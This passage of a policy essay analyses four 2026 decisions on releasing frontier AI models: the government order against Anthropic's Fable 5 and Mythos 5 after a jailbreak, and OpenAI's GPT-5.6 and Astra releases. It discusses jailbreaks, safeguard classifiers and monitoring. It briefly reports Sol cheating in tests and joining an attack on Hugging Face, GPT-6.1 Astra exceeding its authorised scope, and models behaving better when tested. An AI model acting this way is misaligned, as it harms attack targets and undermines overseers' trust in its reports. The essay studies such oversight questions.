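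| California; New York from 2027 | No separate release check | Published framework and risk report | The developer | The developer must disclose; the state must prove a violation | Release after disclosure |

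## How were the release decisions of 2026 made?

Four decisions between June and September 2026 show how such rules work in practice. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI then restricted GPT-6 Astra under its own policy and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

### What Anthropic knew when it released Fable 5

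On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

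Anthropic was therefore making a control argument. It did not deny that the underlying model was dangerous, so it had to show that the safeguards would hold. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that testers found no *universal jailbreak*, a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic later said that its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total on testing.

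Suppose skilled testers need 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. They would have a 37% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours and a 5% chance in 3,000, so about 3,000 hours without success would give 95% confidence that the average is above 1,000. That is useful evidence, but a large criminal group could put in 3,000 hours in a few weeks. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak and relied on monitoring to catch the attackers.

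### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

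On 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

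Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick also cited a law allowing "interim controls" on emerging technology. The letter worked as a provisional order but ran "until further notice", whereas a first order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 45 days.

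The legal basis for this is doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who uses Fable over the internet sees only its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers. However, the Harvard Law Review essay points out that the same rules don't treat finished software as a release of its source code, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the software. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

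### Anthropic's account and the government's

The two sides agreed that Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but disagreed about how much it mattered and whether Anthropic had refused to act.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases. When it later gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

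Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's version, given by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. Sacks considered the jailbreak serious because it offered a route to the abilities of a cyberweapon. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site. The official also said that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning that the government saw Fable as a security threat.

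At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. Anthropic says the Center has since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot check what the Center or the National Security Agency had found by 12 June.

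Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration itself added little danger, but weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could unlock. A task that even Haiku can do is too easy to show whether the jailbreak exposed Fable's most dangerous abilities. Testing the same prompts on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find would be more informative. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

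Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If that is true, finding one in Fable can't much change the odds that its safeguards have a serious hole. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of such a hole was 2% before Amazon's report, and that testers find a narrow jailbreak in 90% of models with a serious hole and 60% of models without one. The report then raises the chance only to about 3%. An official who would stop a model at 1% should already have opposed the launch, and one who would stop it at 5% should still have left it online after the report. The report would change the decision only for an official whose threshold was between 2% and 3%.

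The order is easier to understand if officials had other evidence. A jailbreak of Fable is no reason to take Mythos 5 from vetted partners, who already had a version with fewer safeguards. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a second motive, suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That would explain why the order included Mythos 5 and focused on foreign users. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. Anthropic says the White House did not raise Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, so if that was the main reason for the order, Anthropic spent the first days responding to a different concern.

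### How the suspension ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

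By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. This is strong evidence about that technique, but it doesn't show how well Fable would resist a new one.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls without defining when he would do so, and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. In September he said that the administration now trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", as quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

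Once the letter arrived, the burden was on Anthropic to persuade the department that had issued the order, and the company didn't know what evidence would be enough. Its cooperation seems to have counted at least as much as any test result.

Anthropic acknowledged afterwards that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each jailbreak on four points:

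- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same things. The scores could help officials and developers discuss the same facts. But Anthropic's outline doesn't set a score at which a developer must withdraw a model, which was the issue in the June dispute.

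### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI had been showing the models to the government for about a month. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to government-approved partners. A source said they asked because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The officials were worried about what the model could do and wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

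The preview began the next day with about 20 companies. Officials approved customers case by case, and the criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

OpenAI's evidence combined both kinds of safety argument. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) therefore places the model below the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

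OpenAI tested the safeguards by using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on powerful AI chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure measures effort, but a decision-maker also needs to know how many jailbreaks the search found, how hard they were to find, and whether the fixes held when testers tried again.

The preview was also meant to show whether legitimate users could still do their work. This is evidence about B, the benefit side of the release formula, which companies and officials often leave out. If the safeguards block a hospital's security team half the time, a general release is worth less to defenders than it appears.

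The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models further, while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official disputed that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

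Although nobody formally carried the burden of persuasion, OpenAI had to satisfy officials in practice, since Lutnick had wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but also said that such a process should not become the long-term default. A company would have found it hard to refuse, because the order against Anthropic was two weeks old and still in force. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". This threat can't fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, though, because OpenAI was already working with the government on the release before the order.

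GPT-5.6 is the closest real example of Heron's limited access. A few known companies used the model on its developer's servers for a short period, and further testing took place before its general release. But nobody published what result would have counted as failure, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a demanding test or the officials just found nothing alarming in 13 days.

The review also focused mainly on what customers might do with the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol was one of two OpenAI models involved in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so the public release did not cause it and a longer preview might not have prevented it. But the model itself misbehaved, and METR had already reported in June that Sol cheated unusually often. If a release process covers only misuse, reviewers can overlook such a warning.

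### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

Astra was still in development on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI said its new controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights and more monitoring.

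Here doubt was enough to trigger restrictions, as it was under Anthropic's old policy. Acting on weak evidence was sensible because the restrictions were less disruptive than a ban. Staff could resume a paused project once it met the new requirements, and no customer lost a model they were already using.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began a restricted release two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on the general version might mistake legitimate work for misuse.

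Under OpenAI's policy, a Critical finding leads to stronger safeguards rather than a refusal to release. OpenAI could therefore slow Astra down while it was unsure of the danger and still release it once it was convinced of it. The finding showed that an inability argument would fail, so the release decision depended entirely on the control argument.

Under the release formula, moving from "cannot rule out" to "meets" makes the requirement for the safeguards stricter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Astra has the dangerous ability and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it. The chance of a dangerous release is then 1%, which is just at the ceiling. If Astra certainly has the ability, the same safeguards leave a 10% chance of a dangerous release, so the chance that they fail must come down to 1%, a tenth of what was allowed before.

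Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the attack is relevant to its release because, according to Fortune, OpenAI learned of it about a week after it happened. Monitoring that slow would be a poor basis for a control argument, because a capable model or a criminal could do most of the damage before being detected. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks, added monitoring of its agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. To support Astra's release, it would need to show how quickly the new monitoring detects a planted attack.

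### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal based on conduct

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI authorised. The concern therefore included the model's own behaviour as well as possible misuse by malicious customers.

Since a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, a failure is more reliable evidence than a pass. OpenAI could therefore justify holding a model back with fewer test results than it would need to release it, particularly after the attack on Hugging Face.

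The case for a lower interim bar depends on developers being willing to refuse a release at the last stage. OpenAI did refuse here, with a launch already planned. But refusing may have been unusually easy, because GPT-6 Astra had been available for less than a month and customers lost only the improvement from one version to the next. A company would find it harder to refuse to release a model if its competitors were ahead and it had nothing comparable on sale.

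### Comparing the four decisions

| | Stage | Reason for restriction | Who had to persuade whom | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | After release | A narrow jailbreak and, reportedly, suspected Chinese access | Anthropic had to persuade the Commerce Department | Controls withdrawn after 18 days, following a new classifier and three commitments |
| GPT-5.6 | Before general release | Hacking ability similar to that of Mythos | Officially nobody; in practice, OpenAI had to satisfy officials | General release after 13 days of limited access |
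| GPT-6 Astra | During development, then at release | Critical ability that OpenAI couldn't rule out and later confirmed | OpenAI's staff had to persuade its leadership | Release with the strongest cyber features restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | Failure to stay within authorised limits | OpenAI's staff had to persuade its leadership | Planned release shelved |

Weak evidence of danger was enough to stop or slow a model in the first three cases. This is easiest to defend for Astra in August and for GPT-5.6, because delaying a model that people don't yet have usually does less damage than withdrawing one they rely on. The Fable order is harder to defend because it withdrew a model that, according to Anthropic, was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Acting quickly had some value, since more users also meant more people who could exploit a serious jailbreak, but a narrower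 order could have provided much of the same protection. For example, officials could have let Fable stay online if Anthropic sent all requests about software flaws to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready.

In all three releases, the companies relied on safeguards instead of proof that the model was harmless. OpenAI had to do this for Astra because it had concluded that the model had the dangerous ability. But the companies mostly reported how many hours of testing were done, not the success rates and response times that a control argument needs. Anthropic did report a success rate of 99%, but only for a single known technique.

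None of the decisions rested on a published standard that would lead an outsider to the same answer from the same evidence. OpenAI came closest with Astra, because it had published the Critical threshold in advance and said when it thought the model had crossed it, but the standard for the safeguards was still a matter of judgement. In the two cases involving the government, the developer couldn't know beforehand what would count as enough. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

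These four cases can't show how often such decisions go wrong. They come from two American companies within four months, and they drew attention because somebody stopped or delayed something. Reviews that end without a halt or delay get little notice. If officials reviewed 40 models and intervened in two, a reader who knew only these four cases would think officials intervened half the time.

The outcomes are also hard to interpret. If nobody uses Fable for a serious attack, that could mean the June order was unnecessary, the new classifier worked, or attackers preferred other tools. Even if none of the three releases ever leads to a catastrophe, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a catastrophe rate above 63% per release.
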